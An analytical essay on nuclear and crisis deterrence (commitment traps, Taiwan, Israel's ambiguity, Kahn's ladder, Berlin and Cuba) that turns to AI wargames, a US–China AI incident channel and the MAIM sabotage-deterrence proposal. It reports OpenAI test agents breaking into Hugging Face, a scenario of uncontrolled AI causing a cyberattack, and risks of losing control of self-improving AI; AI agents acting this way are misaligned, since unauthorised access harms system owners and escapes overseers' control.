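Sagan's main objection to calculated ambiguity is that it might work by binding the president. A rival already knows how strong the United States is and roughly how much it cares about the issue, and a hint about nuclear weapons changes neither. The hint can make retaliation more likely only by putting the president's reputation at stake, so that he feels he has to act if the rival ignores him. Sagan calls this the commitment trap. A government cannot gain the extra deterrence without the extra danger, because both come from putting the president's reputation at stake.

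Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that without a threat there is a 20 per cent chance of a chemical attack, and a 1 per cent chance that the president would answer an attack with nuclear weapons. The overall chance of nuclear use is then 0.2 per cent. Now suppose that a vague nuclear threat halves the chance of an attack to 10 per cent, but raises the chance of nuclear retaliation for an attack from 1 to 30 per cent. The overall chance of nuclear use is then 3 per cent, fifteen times as high.

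Sagan's best historical case is Cuba. In September 1962 President John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if there were offensive missiles on the island, and later that the United States "would act" if Cuba acquired the means to attack it, without saying how. The warnings came too late to deter Moscow, which had already decided to send the missiles. When Kennedy learned of them in October, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." He thought that doing nothing after his warnings would increase the danger.

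Kennedy's vagueness did help him in one respect. His staff had drafted a speech announcing an air attack, but he had never promised one, so he could choose a naval blockade instead, though he could no longer do nothing. It is hard to know how much his words mattered, since missiles so close to Florida would have put any president under pressure to respond. The trap seems to be real, but leaders sometimes get out of it. Obama was similarly vague about his response in Syria, came under similar pressure and in the end did not strike.

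The problem gets worse when subordinates are less careful than the president. In the Gulf War, the Marine commander Walter Boomer told a reporter that the answer to a chemical attack would be "something worse, something terrible", and later admitted that he had made this up. In 1998 the general in charge of American nuclear forces went beyond official policy by telling reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction. A rival may not know which official to believe, and a president may feel bound by a promise he never made. Bush's success also makes the problem harder for his successors. Now that he and Baker have published their decision, later presidents may feel they have to be more explicit to avoid looking as if they are bluffing too.

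Survey experiments have done little to measure the trap. Tomz and Levy's team described presidents who had made explicit commitments and then broken them, so we cannot tell from their results how voters would treat a president who had only said that he "would act". An experiment that showed an explicit commitment to one group and an ambiguous one to a similar group, with the same crisis and outcome, would test Sagan's argument more directly.

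Sagan's alternative was a firmer commitment to prompt and devastating conventional retaliation, a threat a president would be more willing to carry out. He still recommended that the United States replace calculated ambiguity more than twenty years later, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023). Russia's war in Ukraine gave the argument new relevance. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Putin's Nuclear Threats and the Commitment Trap* warned that if Biden answered Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats with an explicit one and Putin used a weapon anyway, Biden would have almost no choice but to respond in kind. In September 2022 Sullivan publicly warned Russia of catastrophic consequences without saying what they would be. Putin has not used a nuclear weapon, but as with Saddam, outsiders can't tell how much the warning influenced him.

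### Taiwan and the deterrence of two sides

Bush needed to influence only one government. In *Pivotal Deterrence* (2003), the political scientist Timothy Crawford studied the harder problem of a third state that wants to keep two others from fighting. If it backs one side firmly, that side may become aggressive, but if it rules out involvement, the stronger side may attack. Crawford argued that the third state can restrain both by keeping each afraid that it might decide against them.

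A third state's ability to restrain two rivals through ambiguity depends on how much they need its support. When Turkey was preparing to invade Cyprus in 1964, President Lyndon Johnson warned its government that NATO might not protect it if the invasion provoked the Soviet Union. Turkey had no comparable protector and called off the invasion. Washington had less success in restraining India and Pakistan, which went to war over Kashmir in 1965, because each could look elsewhere for support. Ambiguity can also fail when both sides interpret it hopefully. In July 1914 Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, tried to restrain both camps by avoiding a clear commitment, but German leaders kept hoping that Britain would stay out, while France and Russia hoped that it would join them.

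American policy on Taiwan has a similar logic. In 1979, President Carter recognised Beijing and gave notice that he was ending the US defence treaty with Taiwan's government. Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act, under which the United States sells Taiwan defensive arms, maintains its own capacity to resist an attack on the island, and treats any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force or embargo as a matter of grave concern. The act leaves the response to the president and Congress and does not oblige the United States to fight. China therefore has to consider that an attack might bring in American forces, while Taiwan cannot count on American help if it declares independence.

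American presidents have put pressure on whichever side seemed to need restraining. In late 1995, amid Chinese military exercises, Chinese officials asked Joseph Nye, an American defence official, what the United States would do in a war. He replied that neither side knew and that it would depend on the circumstances. In March 1996, before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, China fired missiles into waters near the island's main ports. President Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups, signalling that the United States might intervene, though its statements remained vague. In 2001 President George W. Bush said he would do whatever it took to help Taiwan defend itself. Two years later, with China's premier beside him, he publicly criticised Taiwan's president for seeming ready to change the status quo.

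In 2020 Richard Haass and David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should say openly that it would respond to a Chinese attack on Taiwan. China's forces had become much stronger, so they thought a vague commitment might no longer be enough. They also thought Washington could restrain Taiwan by restating its opposition to a declaration of independence. Defenders of ambiguity reply that Chinese military planners already assume the United States would intervene. If so, a promise would add little to deterrence, and Beijing might treat it as a revival of the old alliance between Washington and Taipei. The dispute is partly about whether Beijing worries more about American willingness to fight or American ability to win. Better weapons would do more than a clearer promise to convince Beijing that the United States could win.

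Each time Biden promised to defend Taiwan, his officials said that policy had not changed. Under the traditional policy, Washington stated its interest in a peaceful settlement and left its response open. Trump's refusal to answer Xi in May 2026 looks like a return to that practice, but his talk of a bargaining chip gives Beijing reason to wonder how much he cares about the island. When he says that only he knows the answer, China has to guess at one man's preferences, and Schelling thought that kind of guessing would not deter.

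The other half of the policy has changed too. In February 2025 the State Department removed from its Taiwan fact sheet a sentence saying that the United States did not support independence. Trump has reportedly since given Xi that same assurance. Chinese officials have long wanted a U.S. president to say that he "opposes" independence, which would put more pressure on Taipei. Crawford's conditions suggest that ambiguity restrains Taiwan more reliably than China, because Taiwan, unlike China, needs a protector and has only the United States.

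### Doubt about weapons instead of intentions

Israel is vague about whether it has nuclear weapons. It built a reactor at Dimona with French help, and American officials spent much of the 1960s trying to find out whether it was making a bomb there. On 26 September 1969 the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, met President Richard Nixon alone at the White House. Historians, above all Avner Cohen, have used surrounding documents to reconstruct the understanding the two leaders reached. Israel would not test a nuclear weapon or announce that it had one, and the United States would stop pressing it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would end its visits to Dimona.

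Israeli governments still say that Israel will not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In 1968 Yitzhak Rabin, then ambassador in Washington, suggested to American officials that an untested and unannounced weapon would not count as introduced. The policy is therefore more a refusal to confirm than a secret. In 1986 the technician Mordechai Vanunu gave photographs of Dimona to the *Sunday Times*. Outside experts now usually estimate that Israel has about 90 warheads.

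Since nearly everyone believes Israel has nuclear weapons, it gets much of the deterrence it would get from announcing them. Its silence lets Washington avoid a public choice between its ally and its policy against the spread of nuclear weapons. It also helps Arab governments resist demands at home for a bomb of their own. Egypt's ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981 would have been harder to defend after an Israeli test.

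Israel's undeclared arsenal has a mixed record as a deterrent. Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, though mainly in territory that Israel had occupied in 1967. Iraq fired about forty missiles at Israel in 1991, all with conventional warheads. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary, had said publicly that Israel might answer a chemical attack with unconventional weapons, so an American official could invoke an arsenal that Israel did not admit to having. But the doubts about what restrained Saddam apply here too.

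Israel's silence puzzles theorists because a strong state would normally want its rivals to know that it is strong. *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), a blog post about a Columbia University seminar, called this silence the hardest case for standard deterrence theory. The paper presented there, Baliga and Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), explains why both armed and unarmed states might stay vague.

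The model has a big power and a small one. The small power can start a weapons programme, which costs k and succeeds with probability s, and then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A weapon is worth g to the small power if the big power attacks. The small power doesn't know whether the big power is a hawk that attacks regardless, a dove that never attacks, or an opportunist that attacks only if the small power is probably unarmed.

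If the small power refuses inspections, a weapon helps it only when an attack comes. With q as the chance of attack, arming is worth the cost only if:

q > k/(s × g)

Suppose k = 20, s = 0.5 and g = 100, so arming is worthwhile if the chance of attack is above 40 per cent. Suppose also that the small power loses 150 if attacked, and that the big power has a 10 per cent chance of being a hawk, 60 per cent of being an opportunist and 30 per cent of being a dove.

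If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed small power faces a 70 per cent chance of attack and an average loss of 105. An armed one faces attack only from the hawks, and its average loss is 0.1 × (150 − 100) = 5. A programme with a 50 per cent chance of saving 100 is worth 50 and costs 20, so the small power always tries to arm. Without inspections, it can rely on doubt to deter some of the opportunists. But it must still arm sometimes, because if it never did, there would be no doubt and all the opportunists would attack. In this example, it arms just often enough to keep the chance of attack at 40 per cent, which means the hawks and half of the opportunists attack.

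Doubt can therefore replace some weapons, and the big power may gain from it too. Baliga and Sjöström find that whether the big power gains depends on the cost of arming. If arming is very expensive, the small power won't do it even under inspection, so the big power might as well inspect. If arming is very cheap, the small power will probably do it either way, and ambiguity only hides useful information. At costs in between, every type of big power can be better off without inspections, because fewer weapons get built. An armed state may also stay silent to avoid provoking the attack its weapon was supposed to prevent. Revealing the weapon could persuade the big power that the government is reckless and might share weapons with terrorists.

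The model fits Iraq better than Israel, which it fits only partly because the big power Israel had to satisfy was its friend. Saddam had chemical weapons in the early 1990s but not by the end of the decade, and he was vague about them in both periods. When he told his inner circle that the weapons were gone, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

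Baliga and Sjöström assume that their opportunist is less willing to attack an armed state. The American government in 2003 gave Iraq's supposed weapons as its main reason for invading, so doubt about them made it more willing to attack. Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years, was closer to the opportunist in the model. Until the United States invaded, Saddam kept up the doubt that might restrain Iran. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models this situation, in which weakness tempts one enemy and growing strength provokes another. Whether ambiguity makes sense then depends on how hawkish each enemy is and how good its intelligence is.

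## The case for contingency plans and private channels

Part of Saddam's difficulty was that any public statement about his weapons would have reached both Iran and the United States. A private channel to Washington might have let him give each a different answer, but after years of obstructing inspectors, he would have struggled to convince anyone there.

Some strategists think prepared options and private channels matter more in a crisis than anything a government declares in advance. In their view, the debate over whether commitments should be clear or ambiguous overstates the importance of wording. A president whose staff have prepared only a protest note and an all-out attack will probably choose one of them, however well he phrased his warnings. If he has a dozen measures in between, and a way to reach his rival while he uses them, he can apply some pressure, wait for an answer and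 stop.

### Kahn's ladder

The American strategist Herman Kahn compiled the best-known list of these intermediate measures. In *On Escalation* (1965) he described a ladder of 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" at the bottom to "spasm" war at the top, in which governments fire everything they have without calculating. Most of the book is about the rungs in between, which include breaking off diplomatic relations, evacuating part of the population and exploding one nuclear weapon as a demonstration. Kahn did not expect crises to climb the ladder in order, and he thought states could skip rungs or come back down.

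He sorted the rungs into seven groups with a threshold between each group and the next. One threshold separates conventional from nuclear war, and a higher one separates attacks on military targets from attacks on cities. Strategists often call a threshold a firebreak if both sides recognise it and could stop there. Schelling explained why some lines work better than others. Two enemies can keep to "no nuclear weapons" without discussing it, but "only small nuclear weapons" leaves them to guess how small.

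Even the nuclear firebreak is not entirely clear-cut. Kahn put "barely nuclear war" on rung 15 of his escalation ladder, below the threshold for nuclear use, because he could imagine both governments preferring to overlook a nuclear explosion that was, or looked like, an accident.

His ladder can also be used more aggressively. A state that would do better than its rival on the next rung, an advantage strategists call escalation dominance, can threaten to move there. A rival that discovers graded options therefore can't tell whether the state that planned them wants to limit a war or to win one in stages.

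### The Berlin plan of October 1961

Kennedy's officials had written a graded plan four years before Kahn's book. In June 1961 Khrushchev told Kennedy that he would sign a treaty with East Germany by the end of the year and hand it control of the routes into West Berlin. The plans that Kennedy had inherited went from a small convoy testing the road almost directly to general nuclear war. He approved a replacement on 20 October, which became National Security Action Memorandum 109. Officials called it "Poodle Blanket", because it was a cut-down version of a much longer "Horse Blanket". It set out a preferred sequence in four phases:

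1. If the Soviets or East Germans interfered with traffic to Berlin without fully blocking it, the United States, Britain and France would send a platoon or less up the road and give their aircraft fighter escorts.
2. If the blockage continued but serious fighting had not begun, NATO would use an economic embargo, harassment of shipping and the United Nations. It would mobilise and send reinforcements at the same time.
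3. If access was still closed, NATO would fight without nuclear weapons. It could seek control of the air locally, advance into East Germany with a division or more, or blockade Soviet shipping around the world.
4. If the Soviets still pressed on, NATO would use nuclear weapons, first in selective strikes to show that it was willing, then on a limited scale for military advantage, and finally in general war.

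The officials acknowledged that they did not expect phase three, the advance into East Germany, to overcome determined Soviet resistance. Its purpose was to show Moscow that events might soon become irreversible, so Kennedy would have been practising brinkmanship halfway through a plan meant to keep him in control. They also noted that the allies would only partly control the timing and scale of nuclear use in phase four, since the Soviets might use nuclear weapons first.

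The protection that the phases offer depends on how likely the rival is to give way in each one. If it is as likely to give way as to go on in each of the first three, the crisis reaches phase four one time in eight. This is probably too optimistic, because a rival that has already endured an embargo and a mobilisation is likely to be determined. If its chance of giving way falls from 50 per cent in the first phase to 30 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third, the crisis reaches phase four with a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or nearly one time in three.

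The plan can't be credited with ending the Berlin deadline, because Khrushchev withdrew it on 17 October, three days before Kennedy approved the memorandum. The planners also didn't anticipate that year's two best-known events. They had prepared for a blockade of West Berlin, but in August East Germany built a wall to keep its own citizens in. Then, on 22 October, East German guards demanded papers from an American diplomat driving into East Berlin to go to the opera. By 27 October American and Soviet tanks were facing each other at the Checkpoint Charlie crossing.

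According to Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, a private channel helped to end the standoff. He had been meeting Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer in Washington, and later recalled asking him to get the Soviet tanks removed. They pulled back the next morning, and the American tanks then did the same. Historians have only limited documentary evidence for Kennedy's account. If his account is right, a conversation outside the contingency plan did more good that week than the plan did.

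### Cuba, October 1962

A year later, Bolshakov used the same channel to assure Robert Kennedy, falsely, that the Soviet Union was sending Cuba only defensive weapons. He seems to have believed it. By then the president had issued his September warnings against "offensive" missiles, and Moscow had replied publicly that its weapons in Cuba were for defence. Khrushchev could tell himself this was true, since he wanted the missiles partly to deter an American invasion. Americans classed weapons by what they could hit, so they considered these missiles, which could reach Washington, offensive.

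A U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. The armed forces already had plans for air strikes and an invasion, and had begun preparing a blockade. Kennedy and most of his advisers first leaned towards an air strike. They had almost a week to argue in secret, and several of them later thought they would have chosen worse if forced to decide on the first day.

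The Air Force could not promise that a strike would destroy every missile, and the bombs would kill Soviet soldiers, which would put Khrushchev under pressure to retaliate. A blockade began with less violence and left Khrushchev to choose the next step. Kennedy announced it on 22 October and called it a "quarantine", because a blockade is legally an act of war. He could apply it selectively. The Navy let a Soviet tanker through on 25 October and the next day boarded a Lebanese-registered freighter under Soviet charter.

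The choice of a quarantine looks even better in hindsight. American intelligence estimated that there were roughly 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were more than 40,000. They also had short-range nuclear weapons that Kennedy's advisers did not know about and that invading troops might have faced. But the quarantine could only stop new deliveries. Soviet crews kept working on the missiles already on the island, and by 27 October Kennedy's advisers were again discussing an attack.

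That Saturday produced three dangerous incidents that neither leader had ordered:

- Soviet air defence officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. They had failed to reach their commander and did not have Moscow's permission.
- Another U-2, collecting air samples near the North Pole, lost its way and flew over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles went up from Alaska to protect it.
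- American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, come to the surface. They didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. One officer aboard later said that the captain wanted to prepare it for firing and that another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. Other Soviet submariners have disputed parts of this story.

The incident involving the Soviet submarine B-59 complicates the case for private channels. Three days earlier, the United States had sent Moscow a description of the signals it would use to make submarines surface, but the submarine commanders apparently never received it.

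The U-2 shootdown is more encouraging. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that if a surface-to-air missile brought down a U-2, American aircraft would destroy the site responsible. When it happened, several of them wanted to go ahead, but Kennedy decided to wait. He treated the contingency plan as an option, as advocates of such planning say a leader should, but this took a president willing to overrule his own earlier decision.

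Kennedy used the time for a private bargain. In a letter on 26 October, Khrushchev had offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that it also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's written reply accepted the first offer without addressing the demand about Turkey. That evening Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would be removed within four or five months, provided Moscow kept the arrangement secret. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would dismantle the missiles in Cuba. The United States removed the Jupiters from Turkey the following April.

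Kennedy stood firm in public but made a concession in private. A public trade would have angered Turkey and suggested to other allies that Washington might bargain away their defences under pressure. The concession may not have changed Khrushchev's mind. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet records for *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), concluded that Khrushchev had already decided to accept Kennedy's public terms when Dobrynin's report reached him. If so, the assurance made his retreat easier but did not cause it.

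The secrecy also had drawbacks. When the Soviets tried to put the understanding in writing, Robert Kennedy handed the letter back, so Khrushchev had no proof of what he had gained. For decades, most American officials and the public believed that Moscow had yielded to firmness alone. Anyone who took the crisis as a model for later confrontations was relying on an account that left out the American concession.

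Both governments concluded that they needed a faster way to communicate. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October had taken about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct line, which used teleprinters so that leaders would have a written text and time to think. The line proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate.

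### When plans and operations take over

The First World War is the standard warning against relying on plans. By 1914 Germany's only current plan for war with Russia began with an invasion of France through Belgium. German troops had to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days of mobilisation, so Germany could not mobilise and then wait. On 1 August Kaiser Wilhelm II heard, wrongly, that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he asked to send the whole army east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men.

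Russia's generals gave Tsar Nicholas II a similar answer. He wanted to mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone, but they told him that a partial mobilisation would wreck the general one. He ordered the general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and gave in the next day. The two emperors were cousins who wrote to each other directly, so they also had a private channel, but it delayed general mobilisation by less than a day.

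Trachtenberg disputed the usual lesson of 1914 in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), arguing that the statesmen knew general mobilisation meant war and chose it anyway. On that reading, the timetables limited their choices but did not force them into war. Advocates of planning can add that Germany's problem was having only one plan. Kennedy had several during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, including one that did not involve killing anyone at the start.

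The political scientist Barry Posen's objection applies to the options themselves, so adding more of them does not answer it. *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) examined how NATO would fight a conventional war against the Soviet Union. NATO's submarines would go north to hunt Soviet attack submarines in waters where the Soviets also kept their nuclear missile submarines, and NATO crews could not reliably tell the two apart. Allied aircraft would destroy radars that warned of both conventional and nuclear attacks. Moscow might see its ability to retaliate shrinking and conclude that a nuclear first strike was coming, when NATO's commanders were only fighting a conventional war efficiently. B-59 was a small instance of the same problem, and phase three of the Berlin plan, with its air battle and worldwide naval measures, could have produced a large one.

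China has made the problem harder by building missiles, such as the DF-26, that can carry conventional or nuclear warheads. Caitlin Talmadge applied Posen's reasoning to a war over Taiwan in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) and found that an American campaign against China's conventional forces could also threaten its nuclear forces.

Planners can reply that they can put some targets off limits, if they know which ones matter. There is also some evidence that states tolerate more than Posen feared. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used smuggled drones to attack bombers deep inside Russia. The bombers belong to Russia's nuclear forces and had been launching conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but most of its arsenal was untouched and Ukraine could not have followed up with a disarming strike. The Chinese government would have more reason to fear such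 a strike if the United States were destroying its missiles.

AI could widen the problem because researchers and armed forces may share computers. A government that disables a rival's data centre may think it has slowed a research programme, without knowing whether the rival's armed forces also depended on it.

### Rehearsing an AI crisis

Nobody has managed a real confrontation over advanced AI, so planners have turned to games, as they did over Berlin. In September 1961 Schelling ran crisis games in which American officials played both sides, and the participants were struck by how hard it was to start a fight. Schelling valued such games because nobody, however clever, can list the things that would never occur to him, but an opponent may think of them.

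In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND researchers led by Yuna Huh Wong described a game simulating a confrontation in East Asia involving China, the United States and its allies. The forces were AI-enabled, and many weapons could act on their own. Players changed how much autonomy their weapons had to signal resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation.

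The developers of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising focused more on the race to build AI. Players act as governments and companies over several simulated years. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and their co-authors reviewed 43 sessions in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Races between teams tended to be destabilising, and avoiding catastrophe usually required rivals to cooperate. Players reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

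*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (RAND, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants played senior American national security officials after AI systems had caused a severe cyberattack. Their preferred response depended heavily on who they thought was behind it. They considered retaliation if they blamed a foreign government, but had reason to seek that same government's help if they suspected an AI system that nobody controlled. The exercise supported preparing response plans and foreign contacts in advance, because it would be hard for officials to start building them while still working out whom to blame.

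These games are more useful for finding gaps than for predicting behaviour. The designers decide how fast AI improves and how easily agreements fail, and players don't suffer the consequences of starting a war. The results also differ from those of the Berlin games, where the officials hesitated to fight. That difference may come from the technology, or only from the rules and the people playing.

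### The US–China incident channel

Washington and Beijing began to fill one of these gaps in September 2026. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He left out export controls on computer chips, the subject that had derailed the talks in Switzerland two years before.

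Xi's visit to Washington ended with an agreement five days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' texts side by side. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" is Trump's name for AI. The Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The rest of the wording nearly matches, but the Americans promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese "in" November. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*) but kept using its own.

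The difference in names looks harmless for now, but it could matter if someone later argues that a modest system need not be reported because it is not "super". The governments left larger questions open. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had given no start date for the channel and had not specified what information each side would share.

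Bessent gave a little more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text the Treasury released, he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The direct channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. This is narrower than a general crisis line because it makes the country whose model caused the incident responsible for reporting it. He said the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and warned that the two countries' interests would not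 always coincide.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure AI "remains under human control". Xi had said much the same in Washington in September. Until the governments publish a common text, the stronger commitment rests on one American official's account.

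The other results were similarly thin. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account included promises of greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for the wider relationship. Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Trump and Xi also met Putin, and Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that their joint declaration committed the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

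Critics doubt that either government would have much to send through the channel. The policy analysts Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Bills to require this have stalled in Congress. In September, leading companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to find and fix safety problems, but not to report them to a regulator. A new government task force is designing ways to report incidents, but it cannot make anyone use them. The main federal body for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

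China's government has more power over its companies and has recently imposed rules on safety testing and on tracing models. But Lee and Hedlin find that several ministries and agencies share the work on AI safety, with no central, specialised institution. An American official with an urgent question might not know which one to ask.

In the summer's worst incident, between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese hospital network, Beijing would have spent that week deciding how to respond to an apparent American cyberattack, and Washington would have had no explanation to offer. Even an honest early denial could have made things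 worse, because it would later have proved false.

According to VOA, Triolo thinks that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country is a likely trigger for a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Chan's threshold would keep minor incidents out of the channel, but it would also delay a warning until the damage was visible. With a low threshold, each side would reveal more to a competitor about what its models can do and how well it controls them. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

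A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls for hours. In February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused a call from the American defence secretary. Chinese officials may have needed time to agree on a position, or may have thought that talking would reward American behaviour they objected to.

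Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Washington and Moscow built this habit into their direct line from the start. Its operators sent each other test messages every hour, often passages from literature, so that in an emergency both sides would know that the equipment worked and was staffed.

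## The case for deterring AI dominance by threatening sabotage

The incident channel is meant for AI systems that do harm nobody ordered, so it offers little to a government that fears its rival's project will succeed and produce a system powerful enough to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that such a government would threaten to sabotage the project, and that such threats could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

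Their argument starts with fully automated AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". Suppose a company has a system that matches the best human researchers, works 100 times as fast, and can run as 10,000 copies at once. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A rival that reached the same point six months later would then be five years of ordinary progress behind.

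The leading state might use its lead to develop military capabilities that no rival could match, such as a way to track every nuclear submarine or a missile defence that blocks retaliation. It might also lose control of its own AI, which the authors think likely if it runs a recursion at full speed. Its rivals are in danger either way, and a promise to use the system peacefully would not reassure them much, because nobody could enforce it afterwards.

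### From spying to missiles

The authors sketch a ladder of responses that begins with spying on a rival's AI developers. The next step is covert sabotage, which includes stealing a model and spoiling the training of a new one. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply come next, followed by physical strikes on the same targets. The top step is much wider attacks, or threats against things unrelated to AI. The authors think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

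They also think a state could not easily protect itself. No current defence can stop a hypersonic missile from hitting a data centre above ground. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise a project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

This standoff could still turn into a war, so *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes ways to make it more stable. Governments should explain their escalation ladders to each other, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a training run for the start of a general war. They should improve their cyber tools so that leaders are less tempted to use missiles, and build large data centres far from cities in case missiles are used anyway. Inspections would help governments tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. An AI program might carry out the inspection and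 report only whether the site complied, which would protect company secrets. The paper also recommends that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

### A forecast and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will disable a rival's bid for AI dominance, and recommends that they keep their AI projects vulnerable to such attacks. A reader may accept the prediction without the recommendation, or the reverse. Someone who expects sabotage may want to prevent it by fortifying every project, while someone who thinks the threat would make the world safer may doubt that any government would carry it out.

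Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), put numbers on the forecast in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He assumed that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen.

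Delaney describes the result, 25 per cent, as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But his second estimate already includes a delay of that length, so by his own figures the chance of such a delay is 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.6), and 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also gives way. The calculation leaves out the outcome that supporters of deterrence hope for most, in which Washington holds back and China never attacks.

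The paper claimed in March 2025 that MAIM already described relations between the leading AI powers. There has been little public sign of it since. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung) said that the early stages of an intelligence explosion were arguably already visible, because AI agents now do so much of the programming behind new AI. Yet that autumn Washington and Beijing announced a channel for reporting accidents. Covert sabotage is meant to leave few traces, so the lack of public evidence only slightly weakens the claim.

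### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM invites a comparison with MAD, but the two threats work quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | Threatened sabotage (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|
| What does a state threaten? | To devastate the other country | To disable the other country's AI project |
| When would it act? | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| How surely would it work? | Almost certainly, if enough weapons survive the first strike | Unknown: an attack might stop a project, slow it or miss it |
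| What would be left? | Two ruined countries | Two intact countries, and a project that its owner may be able to rebuild |

A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, while a state that sabotages an AI project acts on a prediction about what the project will become, and may be wrong. But sabotage is far less destructive than nuclear retaliation, so a rival may find the threat easier to believe.

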